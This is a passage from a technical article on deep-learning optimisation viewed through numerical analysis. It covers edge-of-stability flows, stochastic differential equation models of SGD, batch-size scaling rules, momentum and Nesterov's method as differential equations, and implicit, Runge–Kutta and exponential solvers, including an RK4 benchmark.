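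*Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* gives the most direct comparison, using three networks with about 30,000 to 157,000 parameters, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error. Each flow started from gradient descent's parameters 500 or 1,000 updates before the sharpness reached the limit. On the fully connected and convolutional networks, rod flow stayed three to four times closer to the iterates than the next-best model. On the Vision Transformer, the distances from the iterates were within a factor of two of each other for all the models that include oscillations, and the central flow was slightly closer than the rest.

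For Adam, the gap between the models was smaller, with the central flow 10 to 40% farther from the iterates than rod flow. On two of the networks, both stayed 20 to 30 times closer to the iterates than an equation without oscillations did, and on the convolutional network they stayed about six times closer.

Before these results, Berthier had judged that models keeping the self-stabilisation cycle improve only slightly on the central flow, because their cycles often have the wrong size or timing. The new rod flow clearly improves on the central flow for gradient descent on two of the three networks. The central flow is often nearly as good for predicting where training goes over thousands of updates, and it is easier to interpret. A model of the onset, or of individual loss spikes, has to include the cycle.

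### What this means for the Euler reading

At the edge of stability, gradient descent is still Euler's method applied to gradient flow, but gradient flow no longer predicts its path. On the small networks tested so far, the average of the iterates approximately follows a corrected differential equation. The second premise of the numerical view therefore holds only for that equation and the averaged path.

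The gradient-norm penalty is present throughout training and is proportional to η. But the central flow's extra term is zero until the sharpness reaches 2/η. It then cancels the component of the gradient that would raise the sharpness further, however large it is.

In gradient flow, the learning rate changes only how far each update moves along a fixed path. In the central flow, a larger learning rate means that each update covers more time, but it also restricts the path to a region of lower sharpness. A solver for an ordinary stiff equation has to use a step small enough for the given curvature, whereas in full-batch training the step is given and the parameters move to where the curvature is low enough for it. Mini-batch training needs a separate analysis, and lower sharpness alone does not establish better accuracy on new data.

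### The initial rise in sharpness

These models explain why the sharpness stops near 2/η but not why it rises. The central flow takes ⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ from the network at each moment and works whether or not this number is positive. Berthier's example has a slope towards higher sharpness built in.

Simplified models reproduce the rise in sharpness. For example, Agarwala, Pedregosa and Pennington found progressive sharpening in a quadratic regression model in 2023. Litman's edge coupling helps explain why the sharpness settles at 2/η. However, Regis and Chewi wrote in February 2026 that the mechanism behind the rise in real deep networks was still unexplained. In September 2026, Berthier called the origin of the sharp valleys in these networks' losses largely an open problem.

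## Mini-batch noise and stochastic differential equations

Central flow and rod flow apply only to full-batch training, and *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* leaves mini-batches to future work. The gradient of the loss on mini-batch k is

∇Lₖ(w) = ∇L(w) + ξₖ,

where ξₖ is a random error that averages to zero. If the batch consists of B independent draws, the covariance of ξₖ is V(w)/B, where V(w) is the covariance of the gradients of single examples.

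A full-batch Euler step has a local error proportional to η², but this random error moves the parameters by ηξₖ, which is proportional to η. If all T/η random errors pointed the same way, their sum would not shrink with η. Because they are independent, they partly cancel, and their variances add up to (T/η) × η²V/B = ηTV/B. The typical distance from gradient flow is therefore proportional to √η. Dividing the learning rate by 100 makes this distance only 10 times smaller, whereas the full-batch error would become 100 times smaller.

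### Adding noise to the equation

A stochastic differential equation (SDE) includes this randomness in the model. Its noise comes from Brownian motion Z(t), a random path whose changes over separate time intervals are independent and follow a normal distribution with variance equal to the length of the interval. The usual model of mini-batch training is

dw = −∇L(w) dt + √(η/B) V(w)^(1/2) dZ.

The first term, the drift, is gradient flow. During one update, which lasts a time η, Z changes by about √η. The noise term multiplies this change by another √η, so the random movement per update is proportional to η, as in real training. Applying Euler's method to the SDE gives gradient descent with normally distributed errors that have the same mean and covariance as the mini-batch errors.

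The same group that proposed this model in *Stochastic modified equations and adaptive stochastic gradient algorithms* (2015) later proved in what sense it approximates training. Li, Tai and E (2018), in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I*, compare averages, because a training run and a solution of the SDE draw their randomness from unrelated sources and have no reason to follow the same path. The SDE is a weak approximation of order p if, for every sufficiently smooth function g that grows no faster than a polynomial, some constant C independent of η gives

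|E g(wₙ) − E g(w(nη))| ≤ Cηᵖ for all n up to T/η.

E denotes the average over all random draws. Taking g to be a parameter, or a product of two parameters, shows that the means and covariances must agree. A strong approximation would require the individual paths to stay close.

The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The draws are independent and come from the same distribution.
- Each example's gradient is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes at a bounded rate as the parameters move. The bound may differ between examples, but all its moments must be finite.
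- The loss is twice continuously differentiable, the gradient of ‖∇L‖² is Lipschitz, and the derivatives of L up to fourth order grow no faster than a polynomial.

Under these conditions, the SDE is a second-order weak approximation of SGD if its drift includes the gradient-norm penalty from backward error analysis. Without the penalty, the approximation is first-order and requires slightly less smoothness of the loss. The proof relies on the mean and second moments of a single SGD update matching those of the SDE over one step, up to an error of order η³. The third moments are themselves of order η³, so the result doesn't depend on the noise distribution beyond its mean and covariance.

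The first-order result is weaker than it looks, because plain gradient flow, which has no noise, is also a first-order approximation in this sense (Ankirchner and Perko, 2024). Over a fixed time, the variance of the parameters is proportional to η, so the definition allows the error from leaving it out. The constant C also depends on T and on the number of parameters, and Li, Tai and E do not estimate it tightly, so the theorem can't be used to find a learning rate at which the SDE is accurate for a given network. ReLU networks also violate the theorem's smoothness condition because they have kinks.

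### Scaling the learning rate with the batch size

In the first-order SDE, the learning rate and batch size appear only as the ratio η/B. Multiplying both by κ, as in the linear scaling rule, therefore leaves the equation unchanged, and each update covers κ times as much time. For example, four updates with η = 0.1 and B = 256 move the parameters by about −0.4∇L, with noise variance 4 × 0.1²V/256. One update with η = 0.4 and B = 1,024 has the same average and variance.

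*On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) derives the rule by adding up consecutive updates in this way. Only the summed noise has to be approximately normal, so the argument works for small batches. It also assumes that the learning rate is far below the stability limit.

Adam needs a different rule because it divides by the square root of the average squared gradient, ν. When noise dominates the gradient, √ν is proportional to 1/√B, so Adam's effective learning rate is proportional to η√B. Keeping this effective rate proportional to B requires η to grow as √B. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (Malladi, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) derived SDEs for RMSProp and Adam that lead to this square-root rule, and confirmed it in experiments on vision and language tasks.

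The rule also changes Adam's other settings. Each update covers κ times as much time, so the averages must span 1/κ as many updates. The rule therefore multiplies 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂ by κ. The constant ε under the square root shrinks by a factor of κ, as ν does. Going from B = 256 to B = 1,024 doubles η and changes β₁ from 0.9 to 0.6 and β₂ from 0.999 to 0.996. Starting from β₁ = 0.9, the complete rule cannot work beyond κ = 10, where β₁ reaches zero.

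*Effective continuous equations for adaptive SGD* (2025) derives a family of rules that preserve the memory and randomness of these methods, with the square-root rule at one end. Evidence on language models is mixed. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) cites experiments with a fixed number of training tokens, in which the best learning rate for AdamW and Muon grew roughly as √B. But a heuristic argument that does not use SDEs gives the same rule, so these experiments only weakly support the SDE. The paper also cites a finding that the best learning rate for Adam-like methods can rise and then fall as the batch grows. This fits the derivation above, which holds only while the gradient is small compared with the noise.

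*The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* compared grids of 216 and 648 complete rules in two training settings. No rule was best in both, and rules derived from SDEs conflicted with those derived from convergence bounds. On a noisy quadratic, different rules worked best in directions with different ratios of curvature to noise, which suggests that no single rule suits every direction of a network's loss.

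### Testing the SDE on real networks

Simulating the SDE directly for a large network takes too much computation. Li, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, found a cheaper way to approach it, called SVAG. At each update, SVAG draws two mini-batches and combines their gradients with the weights

(1 + √(2ℓ − 1))/2 and (1 − √(2ℓ − 1))/2,

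and it divides the learning rate by ℓ. The weights add up to 1, so the average gradient stays the same. Their squares add up to ℓ, so the noise variance is ℓ times larger, which offsets the smaller learning rate. With ℓ = 1 the weights are 1 and 0, and the method is ordinary mini-batch training. With ℓ = 5 they are 2 and −1. As ℓ increases, the runs converge to the SDE, so a comparison of small and large ℓ tests the approximation. On common networks, the SDE captured both training and test performance reasonably well.

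Li, Malladi and Arora also derive a measurable condition necessary for the SDE approximation and the linear scaling rule to hold. The expected squared length of an update is η²‖∇L‖² plus η² times the total noise variance. When linear scaling multiplies the learning rate and batch size by κ, the noise term per unit of time stays constant, but the gradient term grows by a factor of κ. This matters in scale-invariant layers, where squared movement lengthens the weight vector. The rule should therefore fail once κ approaches the ratio of noise variance to squared gradient norm.

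The SDE can also fail when the noise is far from Gaussian, even if the mean and covariance match. If the learning rate and batch size shrink together under the linear scaling rule, training can in theory approach a Lévy process with sudden jumps instead.

Sampling without replacement breaks another assumption. *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (2026), for example, explicitly assumes sampling with replacement in its derivation, but in practice an epoch usually visits each example once. If the parameters stayed fixed during an epoch of m mini-batches, the gradient errors would cancel exactly, while the SDE would predict a variance of mη²V/B. Because the parameters do move, the errors cancel only partly. The problem is smaller when a model trains on a stream of new examples without repeats.

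Large learning rates cause an error that is easy to calculate. On the quadratic ½λx², suppose that the gradient noise has a constant variance v/B. Mini-batch training settles at a variance of

ηv/(Bλ(2 − ηλ)),

whereas the SDE predicts ηv/(2Bλ). The true variance is 5% larger at ηλ = 0.1, twice as large at 1 and 20 times as large at 1.9. Above 2, training diverges but the SDE still predicts a steady state. The second-order equation does even worse here, because the added penalty pulls x more strongly towards zero and reduces the predicted variance. This does not contradict the theorem, which allows an error of order η² in a variance that is itself of order η.

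In the full-batch limit the noise disappears and the SDE becomes gradient flow, as *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory* (2026) notes. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) also treats gradient flow as the simplest adequate model when the noise is small enough. The SDE therefore misses the edge of stability. Cohen and colleagues had already required any general account of mini-batch training to reproduce the edge of stability when the batch is the whole dataset.

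### Noise in the curvature

*Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) proposes modelling SGD as deterministic steps on a loss surface that changes with every mini-batch, rather than as noisy steps on a fixed surface. On this view, the mini-batch changes the curvature as well as the gradient.

A model with one parameter shows the difference. Let every mini-batch have its minimum at x = 0 and a loss ½hₖx², where the curvature hₖ has mean a and variance s². An update multiplies x by 1 − ηhₖ, so it multiplies the average of x² by 1 − 2ηa + η²(a² + s²). This is at most 1 if

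a + s²/a ≤ 2/η.

For the SDE, the corresponding condition is s²/a ≤ 2/η. The SDE includes the effect of the varying curvature, because V depends on x, but omits that of the average curvature a. With η = 0.01 and a = 100, training becomes unstable when s exceeds 100, whereas the SDE becomes unstable only above about 141. With full batches, s is zero and the SDE is stable at any learning rate.

### The edge of stochastic stability

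In mini-batch training, the sharpness S usually settles below 2/η, and smaller batches make it lower. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found a different measure of curvature that does settle at 2/η:

Batch Sharpness = E[∇LₖᵀHₖ∇Lₖ] / E[‖∇Lₖ‖²]

Hₖ is the Hessian of the mini-batch loss, and the averages run over all possible mini-batches. The ratio measures how curved each mini-batch's loss is along its own gradient. In experiments on fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, mostly trained on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error, the ratio rose early in training and then hovered around 2/η, whatever the batch size.

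With a fixed learning rate, mini-batch noise makes the parameters oscillate even on a gently curved quadratic. Andreyev and Beneventano show that another ratio, E[∇LₖᵀH∇Lₖ]/‖∇L‖², is close to 2/η during any such steady oscillation. A quantity that stays at 2/η is therefore not, by itself, proof that curvature limits training.

They therefore changed the learning rate and batch size during training. Once Batch Sharpness had reached 2/η, raising the learning rate or shrinking the batch made the loss spike, after which Batch Sharpness settled at the new 2/η. Making the same changes earlier caused no such spike. The ordinary sharpness was below both the old and the new limit, so it could not explain the spikes. Changing the batch size is an especially good test because it does not alter the full-batch loss surface. Lowering the learning rate or enlarging the batch let the curvature rise again.

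The type of noise also mattered in experiments that compared mini-batches of 16 examples with noisy versions of full-batch gradient descent. Adding Gaussian noise to the gradient did not keep the sharpness well below 2/η, but randomly reweighting the training examples did, because reweighting also changes the Hessian. The paper concludes that standard SDEs cannot describe where training settles.

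They prove that once Batch Sharpness exceeds 2/η by a small margin, the average squared mini-batch gradient grows exponentially on a quadratic. In the one-parameter model, however, comparing Batch Sharpness with 2/η does not give the exact stability limit. If hₖ is 1 or 100 with equal probability, Batch Sharpness is 99.99, but the average of x² grows only if 2/η is below about 99.02. The evidence that this curvature limits training therefore comes more from the changes made during training than from the theorem.

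### Why the ordinary sharpness settles lower

Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, extend self-stabilisation to mini-batches. To stop the sharpness from rising, the oscillations need the same average squared size as with full batches. Mini-batch noise keeps adding to the oscillations, so they can stay at this size only if the sharpness is low enough to damp them. Balancing the two effects gives

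2/η − S ≈ ηv‖∇S‖²/(4B⟨∇S, −∇L⟩),

where v is now the variance of single-example gradients along the top eigenvector. The derivation treats the local geometry as constant and neglects the correlation between the sharpness and the size of the oscillations.

The authors trained networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01, so that 2/η was 200:

| Network | Batch size | Sharpness late in training |
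|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 5,000 (full batch) | 207.8 |
| Fully connected | 1,000 | 207.4 |
| Fully connected | 50 | 190.8 |
| Convolutional | 5,000 (full batch) | 202 |
| Convolutional | 50 | 131 |

On the fully connected network, the gap from the full-batch value shrank as B^(−1.27) rather than the predicted B^(−1). Andreyev and Beneventano found no consistent power law across learning rates and architectures. The two findings are compatible if the path to the edge changes the geometric factors in the formula, but then the formula cannot predict the final sharpness from the batch size alone.

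### Momentum reverses its effect

Heavy-ball momentum raises the stability limit with full batches, but Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that it lowers the limit with small ones. They used the form of momentum that adds the whole gradient to the running average. Batch Sharpness, which they define slightly differently as the average of the ratios, settled near 2(1 − β)/η for small batches and near 2(1 + β)/η for large ones, or 0.2/η and 3.8/η for β = 0.9. When they trained on 8,000 images, batches of up to 16 examples counted as small. Much practical training on CIFAR-10 falls between the two regimes.

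Their analysis of the one-parameter model explains the reversal. With momentum, the stability condition becomes

a/(1 + β) + s²/(a(1 − β)) ≤ 2/η.

Momentum reduces the contribution of the average curvature but increases that of the varying curvature. With β = 0.9, it almost halves the first and multiplies the second by ten.

Changing the hyperparameters during training again supported the interpretation. In a run with batches of 16, η = 0.004 and β = 0.9, raising either β to 0.95 or η to 0.0067 made the loss spike. With small batches, momentum training also reached about the same sharpness as plain mini-batch training with a learning rate of η/(1 − β), although the two followed different paths. The experiments cover only image classifiers up to the size of ResNet-18, and there is no direct proof that Batch Sharpness sets the stability limit with momentum.

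### An averaged flow for mini-batches

In November 2026, Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, published equations that combine mini-batch noise with a finite learning rate. They follow the mean m and covariance C of the parameters over many runs from the same starting point. The mean follows the central flow's equation, with C in place of the covariance of the oscillations. In the one-parameter model with added gradient noise of variance v/B, the covariance changes at the rate

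−2aC + η(a² + s²)C + ηv/B,

apart from a term that vanishes at a steady state. The SDE lacks the part ηa²C. Including it gives the exact steady variance on a quadratic and puts the full-batch instability at 2/η. With full batches, the equations recover self-stabilisation and the central flow. Variation in the curvature between mini-batches lowers the stability limit.

Schmid and Murray tested the equations on a linear network with eight parameters, using 800 runs for each comparison. At high learning rates and small batch sizes, the equations predicted the average loss much more accurately than gradient flow did. On a small nonlinear network that distinguishes the digits 0 and 1, they predicted the mean of 256 runs to within sampling error over 200 updates. At low and moderate noise, the predicted total variance was within 10% of the measured value.

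The equations fail when the distribution of the parameters is far from normal. Repeated multiplication by random mini-batch curvatures tends to produce such distributions, with a few runs very far from the mean. The covariance matrix, like the Hessian, is too large to compute for most networks. Unlike the central flow, which averages one run over time, these equations average over many runs. If those runs descend into different valleys, their mean may not lie in any of them.

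## Momentum, implicit steps and higher-order solvers as training methods

Numerical analysis can also suggest new optimisers. A designer can choose a differential equation whose solutions reach a low loss quickly, choose a solver for it, and use the solver's formula as the update rule. Momentum methods replace gradient flow with a different equation, while implicit and higher-order methods keep gradient flow and change the solver.

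### Momentum as mass and friction

The velocity of gradient flow depends only on the current slope. A ball of mass μ that rolls over the loss surface with friction c has inertia as well, and obeys

μ d²w/dt² + c dw/dt = −∇L(w).

To discretise this equation with a time step h, replace the velocity with (wₙ − wₙ₋₁)/h and the acceleration with (wₙ₊₁ − 2wₙ + wₙ₋₁)/h². Solving for wₙ₊₁ gives

wₙ₊₁ = wₙ − (h²/μ)∇L(wₙ) + (1 − ch/μ)(wₙ − wₙ₋₁).

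This is heavy-ball momentum with η = h²/μ and β = 1 − ch/μ. Boris Polyak introduced the method in 1964. Each update repeats a fraction β of the previous move and adds a gradient step.

The same update fits more than one equation, because η and β do not fix the unit of time. If the mass is 1, each update covers a time √η, so with η = 0.01 and β = 0.9 the time step is 0.1 and the friction is 1. If each update covers a time η instead, as in gradient descent, the mass is η and the friction is 1 − β. When η shrinks with β fixed, the mass goes to zero and the equation becomes gradient flow at 1/(1 − β) times the usual speed. At small learning rates, momentum with β = 0.9 therefore acts much like a learning rate ten times larger. The inertia remains only if β approaches 1 as η shrinks.

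Momentum speeds up descent in the valley L = ½(100x² + y²) because successive gradient steps along y have the same sign and accumulate. With η = 0.033 and β = 0.67, heavy-ball momentum brings both coordinates to 1% of their starting values in about 45 updates, compared with about 230 for gradient descent at its best constant learning rate. This speedup does not extend to every convex loss. In *Acceleration via Symplectic Discretization of High-Resolution Differential Equations*, Shi, Su and colleagues (2019) note that heavy-ball momentum is provably faster near a minimum but generally has no such guarantee when it starts far from one.

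### Nesterov's method

Yurii Nesterov's method of 1983 does have a global guarantee. It computes the gradient at a point v, further along the current direction of motion:

wₙ = vₙ₋₁ − η∇L(vₙ₋₁)

vₙ = wₙ + [(n − 1)/(n + 2)](wₙ − wₙ₋₁)

Su, Boyd and Candès (2015), in *A Differential Equation for Modeling Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method*, found the equation that this method approaches as η shrinks. They let each update cover a time √η, so that t = n√η. The momentum coefficient (n − 1)/(n + 2) is about 1 − 3/n, or 1 − 3√η/t. Expanding the differences between successive iterates in Taylor series and matching the terms of order √η gives

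d²w/dt² + (3/t) dw/dt + ∇L(w) = 0,

with zero initial velocity. The friction 3/t is strong at first, so the ball moves without oscillating. Later the friction fades, and the ball overshoots the minimum and swings back.

On a convex loss with a minimum at w*, the quantity

t²(L(w) − L*) + 2‖w + ½t dw/dt − w*‖²

never rises along a solution. It starts at 2‖w₀ − w*‖², so the gap L(w) − L* is at most 2‖w₀ − w*‖²/t². The constant 3 is the smallest that guarantees a rate of 1/t².

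The equation also suggests why the method is fast. With η = 0.0001, 100 updates cover a time of 1, whereas 100 updates of gradient descent cover a time of only 0.01 along gradient flow. At sharpness S, the longest stable time step for a simple discretisation is about 2/√S, compared with 2/S for gradient descent. For S = 10,000, these limits are 0.02 and 0.0002.

### Why the equation does not determine the speed

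A faster equation does not necessarily give a faster algorithm. If we multiply the right-hand side of gradient flow by 100, every solution reaches the minimum 100 times sooner, but the largest stable step size for Euler's method also shrinks by a factor of 100, so the number of updates stays the same.

Walker and Zhang (2019), in *On the stability of optimization algorithms*, studied differential equations along which the loss gap falls as 1/tᵖ. They discretised them with a mixture of explicit and implicit Euler steps of size δ. For a strongly convex quadratic and δ < 1/S, they proved that the method remains stable while the number of updates is below (4/(Sp²δᵖ))^(1/(p−2)). With S = 1 and δ = 0.1, this bound is about 444 updates when p = 3 and 50 when p = 4.

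The choice of solver matters even for a single equation. Shi and colleagues compared three versions of Euler's method:

- Explicit Euler updates the position and the velocity from their old values.
- Symplectic Euler moves the position with the old velocity, then updates the velocity with the gradient at the new position.
- Implicit Euler uses the new values in both updates, so it has to solve an equation at each step.

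They applied these schemes to a more detailed equation for Nesterov's method on losses whose curvature lies between m and S. This equation contains a friction term, √ηH dw/dt, that the corresponding equation for heavy-ball momentum lacks. The term is strongest in directions of high curvature, and it arises because the gradient at v differs from the gradient at w by roughly H(v − w).

For S/m = 10,000, their theorems guarantee that the bound on the loss gap falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) within roughly the following numbers of updates:

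| Scheme | Nesterov's equation | Heavy-ball equation |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | 800,000 | 480,000 |
| Symplectic Euler | 900 | 160,000 |
| Implicit Euler | 400 | 400 |

These are upper bounds, so the actual numbers may be lower. The symplectic scheme is fast on Nesterov's equation because it remains stable at a learning rate of 4/(9S), while the guarantee for the explicit scheme uses m/(100S²). Nesterov's update differs from the symplectic scheme only by a factor close to 1. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on Nesterov Acceleration* (2019) gives a similar interpretation and concludes that the curvature-dependent friction seems essential.

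A more accurate solver does not remove the problem. *Accelerated optimization algorithms and ordinary differential equations* (2024) notes that standard solvers such as Runge–Kutta methods do not produce acceleration from Nesterov's equation. *Direct Runge-Kutta Discretization Achieves Acceleration* (2018) gives a different second-order equation for which any Runge–Kutta method produces acceleration with a suitable step size. A solver can also be very accurate at each step and still give the wrong long-term behaviour. *On the connections between optimization algorithms, Lyapunov functions, and differential equations* (2023) gives the example of a frictionless oscillator. Its exact solution repeats forever, but most numerical solutions eventually spiral inwards or outwards, however accurate the method.

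### Backward Euler and the proximal point method

Gradient descent uses the slope at the start of the step. Backward Euler, the implicit scheme applied to gradient flow, uses the slope at the end:

wₙ₊₁ = wₙ − η∇L(wₙ₊₁)

On a quadratic, an implicit step multiplies the component with curvature λ by 1/(1 + ηλ), which lies between 0 and 1 for any positive η and λ. In the valley with η = 0.1, one step multiplies x by 0.09 and y by 0.91, whereas gradient descent would multiply x by −9.

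The same step comes from minimising

L(w) + ‖w − wₙ‖²/(2η),

because the gradient of this expression is zero exactly when w satisfies the backward Euler equation. Optimisation theory calls this the proximal point method. An exact minimiser cannot have a higher loss than wₙ, since the expression equals L(wₙ) at w = wₙ and the distance term is never negative.

Finding the minimiser is often as hard as minimising L itself, as Eftekhari, Vandereycken and colleagues (2018) point out in *Explicit stabilised gradient descent for faster strongly convex optimisation*. The simplest approach is to put a guess for wₙ₊₁ into the right-hand side, compute a new guess and repeat. On a quadratic, this converges from a general guess only if η < 1/S, a stricter limit than gradient descent's. Newton's method avoids this limit but has to solve a linear system with the matrix I + ηH.

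Where curvature is negative, backward Euler can also converge to a saddle point that gradient flow would leave. On the saddle ½(x² − y²), each step multiplies y by 1/(1 − η), which is −0.5 when η = 3. The proximal problem then has no minimum, and the solution of the backward Euler equation is only a stationary point. Dherin and colleagues cite successful uses of first-order implicit methods for physics-informed networks, which learn to satisfy a given differential equation, but say higher-order implicit methods often require too much computation for neural networks.

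### Runge–Kutta methods

A Runge–Kutta method computes gradients at several points and moves along their weighted average:

wₙ₊₁ = wₙ − η Σᵢ bᵢ∇L(uᵢ), with uᵢ = wₙ − η Σⱼ aᵢⱼ∇L(uⱼ)

The method has one stage for each point uᵢ. If each uᵢ depends only on earlier ones, the method is explicit and needs no equation solver. The designer chooses the coefficients so that the Taylor series of the step matches that of the exact solution up to the chosen order. First order requires the bᵢ to sum to 1, and second order also requires the sum of all bᵢaᵢⱼ to be ½. Heun's method, for example, averages the gradients at wₙ and at wₙ − η∇L(wₙ).

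The classical fourth-order method, RK4, computes a gradient at the starting point, two successive gradients half a step ahead and one a full step ahead. It averages them with weights 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6. Halving the step size divides its global error by about 16, compared with 2 for Euler's method.

Stability improves much less. On a quadratic, with z = ηλ, RK4 multiplies a component by

1 − z + z²/2 − z³/6 + z⁴/24,

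the first five terms of the series for exp(−z). This stays between −1 and 1 up to z ≈ 2.79. Four steps of Euler's method, which take the same number of gradients, can cover a time of up to 8/λ. If stability limits the step, RK4 therefore covers only about a third as much time for the same computation.

Chebyshev methods give up accuracy to gain stability. A two-stage method multiplies each component by 1 − z + az², where a is a constant. Heun's method uses a = ½ to match the exact solution to second order, and is stable up to z = 2. With a = ⅛ the method is only first-order accurate, but it is stable up to z = 8. The step then amounts to two Euler steps of 0.15η and 0.85η, so it applies the principle of Young's step sizes within a single solver step. With s stages, the best choice of coefficients gives the multiplier Tₛ(1 − z/s²), which is stable up to z = 2s². Here Tₛ is the Chebyshev polynomial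 defined by Tₛ(cos θ) = cos(sθ).

| Method | Gradients per step | Longest stable step | Stable time per gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | 1 | 2/λ | 2/λ |
| Heun | 2 | 2/λ | 1/λ |
| RK4 | 4 | 2.79/λ | 0.70/λ |
| Chebyshev, 2 stages | 2 | 8/λ | 4/λ |
| Chebyshev, 10 stages | 10 | 200/λ | 20/λ |

At some values of z, the Chebyshev multiplier is exactly 1 or −1, so the component does not shrink. Eftekhari and colleagues add damping, which slightly shortens the stable range but makes every component in the given curvature range shrink. With their suggested damping, the method needs eight stages per step on the valley. Each step shrinks both coordinates to at most 0.415 times their previous size, so six steps, or 48 gradient evaluations, reduce them to below 1% of their starting size. This is about as fast as well-tuned heavy-ball momentum. In experiments on non-quadratic, strongly convex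 losses, their method outperformed Nesterov's.

The method needs bounds on the largest and smallest curvature, and on a deep network both change during training and from one mini-batch to the next. Stillfjord and Williamson (2022), in *SRKCD*, measured the sharpness of mini-batches of 32 images for a convolutional network and found a mean of 1,380 and a standard deviation of 549. Their stochastic version of the method uses the same mini-batch for all stages of a step. On a convex problem with 50 parameters, ordinary mini-batch training worked well at learning rates from 0.3 to 0.42, and the five-stage version did about equally well from 0.5 to 10.2. But it used five times as many gradients, and the paper tests stability rather than efficiency.

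### A benchmark of RK4

Dherin and colleagues tested RK4 on seven image-classification tasks in 2025. They started from highly tuned training set-ups, replaced the optimiser with RK4 and tuned only its learning rate and batch size. They describe the comparison as deliberately unfavourable to RK4, because the other settings suited the original optimiser. The table gives the highest test accuracy during training, averaged over five runs.

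| Data | Network | Original optimiser | Its accuracy | RK4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected | Adam | 96.64% | 96.88% |
| MNIST | Small convolutional | Momentum | 98.64% | 98.53% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fully connected | Adam | 85.6% | 86.02% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Small convolutional | Momentum | 90.12% | 90.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide residual | Momentum | 97.10% | 96.78% |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide residual | Momentum | 81.89% | 78.81% |
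| ImageNet | Vision Transformer | NAdamW | 78.5% | 61.2% |

RK4 was competitive on the simple tasks and fell far behind on the hardest one. The authors suspect that common techniques such as weight decay, batch normalisation (which rescales a layer's outputs using batch statistics) and learning-rate schedules interfere with RK4. But the original optimisers also had advantages unrelated to integration accuracy. All of them use momentum, and Adam and NAdamW also rescale each parameter's gradient. The table has no row for plain gradient descent, so it cannot show what the higher order contributes.

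The comparison also gave both optimisers the same number of steps, although RK4 computes four gradients per step. On CIFAR-10, RK4 used batches of 512 images and the other optimiser used 128, so RK4 processed 16 times as many images in its gradient calculations and was still slightly less accurate. The five Vision Transformer runs took about 26 hours with RK4 and 12 with NAdamW. According to the paper, RK4 takes about as long as Adam when all the gradient data fit in the device's memory, but more than twice as long for a residual network with batches of 8,192 images.

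Batch size also affected test accuracy. The authors trained networks with three hidden layers of 500 units on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST for 10,000 steps. RK4 had better test accuracy than Adam with batches of 16, but worse with all 60,000 images in each batch. The authors attribute RK4's lower full-batch accuracy to the missing discretisation error, which they believe steers first-order methods towards flatter minima. Comparing RK4 with Adam does not isolate this effect, particularly because Adam's first correction usually has the opposite sign to that of gradient descent.

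The authors then tried three changes to RK4, mainly on the same small networks with full batches:

- They preconditioned the gradient, dividing each entry by the square root of 1 plus the sum of its past squares. This narrowed the gap with Adam and worked better than the standard AdaGrad formula, which has a small constant in place of the 1.
- They shortened the step where the gradient changes quickly, using the learning rate c/[1 + (c/2)(‖H∇L‖/‖∇L‖)ᵖ]. With p = 0.8 and a tuned maximum c, RK4 beat tuned Adam on both datasets.
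- They applied momentum to the averaged Runge–Kutta gradients, with β = 0.95. This gave better test accuracy than both Adam and unmodified RK4.

All three also did well in smaller experiments on CIFAR-10. The paper does not test them on the ImageNet transformer, where RK4 fell furthest behind. Preconditioning and momentum change the differential equation being solved, so their success is not evidence that following plain gradient flow more closely helps.

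Earlier evidence is mixed. Dherin and colleagues cite two studies in which Runge–Kutta methods reached higher accuracy than mini-batch gradient descent, but neither study compared them with stronger optimisers. *An empirical analysis of the optimization of deep network loss surfaces* (Im, Tao and Branson, 2016) compared seven optimisers, including a second-order Runge–Kutta method with and without Adam. Starting from the same parameters, the optimisers reached different solutions with similar validation accuracy, although pairs of the resulting networks disagreed on about 8% of labels.

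### Stiff and exponential solvers

Researchers began treating training as a stiff equation in the 1980s. *Efficient training of the backpropagation network* (Owens and Filkin, 1989) proposed a stiff solver to remedy the instability and slow convergence of gradient descent. *Training of a time-delay neural network for speech recognition* (Bappert and Jobst, 1993) confirmed in tests that its training problem was stiff and applied a method by Gear. Stiff solvers are usually implicit and can take long steps once the fast directions have settled. The linear algebra they require is feasible for a small network but not for one with a billion parameters.

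Lowell and Kastner (2024), in *Training on the Edge of Stability Is Caused by Layerwise Jacobian Alignment*, used a cheaper approach that treats only the steepest directions specially. If the gradient has component c along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, a quadratic approximation of gradient flow moves the parameters along it by

−c(1 − exp(−λΔt))/λ

in a time Δt. This exponential Euler step uses the exact solution of the approximation, so it does not overshoot. The remaining directions get an ordinary Euler step. In the valley with Δt = 0.1, the method multiplies x by 0.00005 and y by 0.9.

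Lowell and Kastner applied the exponential formula to as many top eigenvectors as the network has outputs. They limited Δt to the inverse of the next eigenvalue, which kept training away from the edge of stability. They trained 368 fully connected networks, six layers deep and 512 units wide, on small sets of images, heart recordings and sentences.

Sharpness grew by a factor of up to 5.45 during training, mainly because the layers became aligned, meaning that the changes one layer amplifies most increasingly matched those that later layers amplify. A measure of this alignment grew by a factor of up to 29, and its peak was higher for larger datasets. Alignment is therefore a likely mechanism for progressive sharpening in these networks, but these results do not explain why training aligns the layers.

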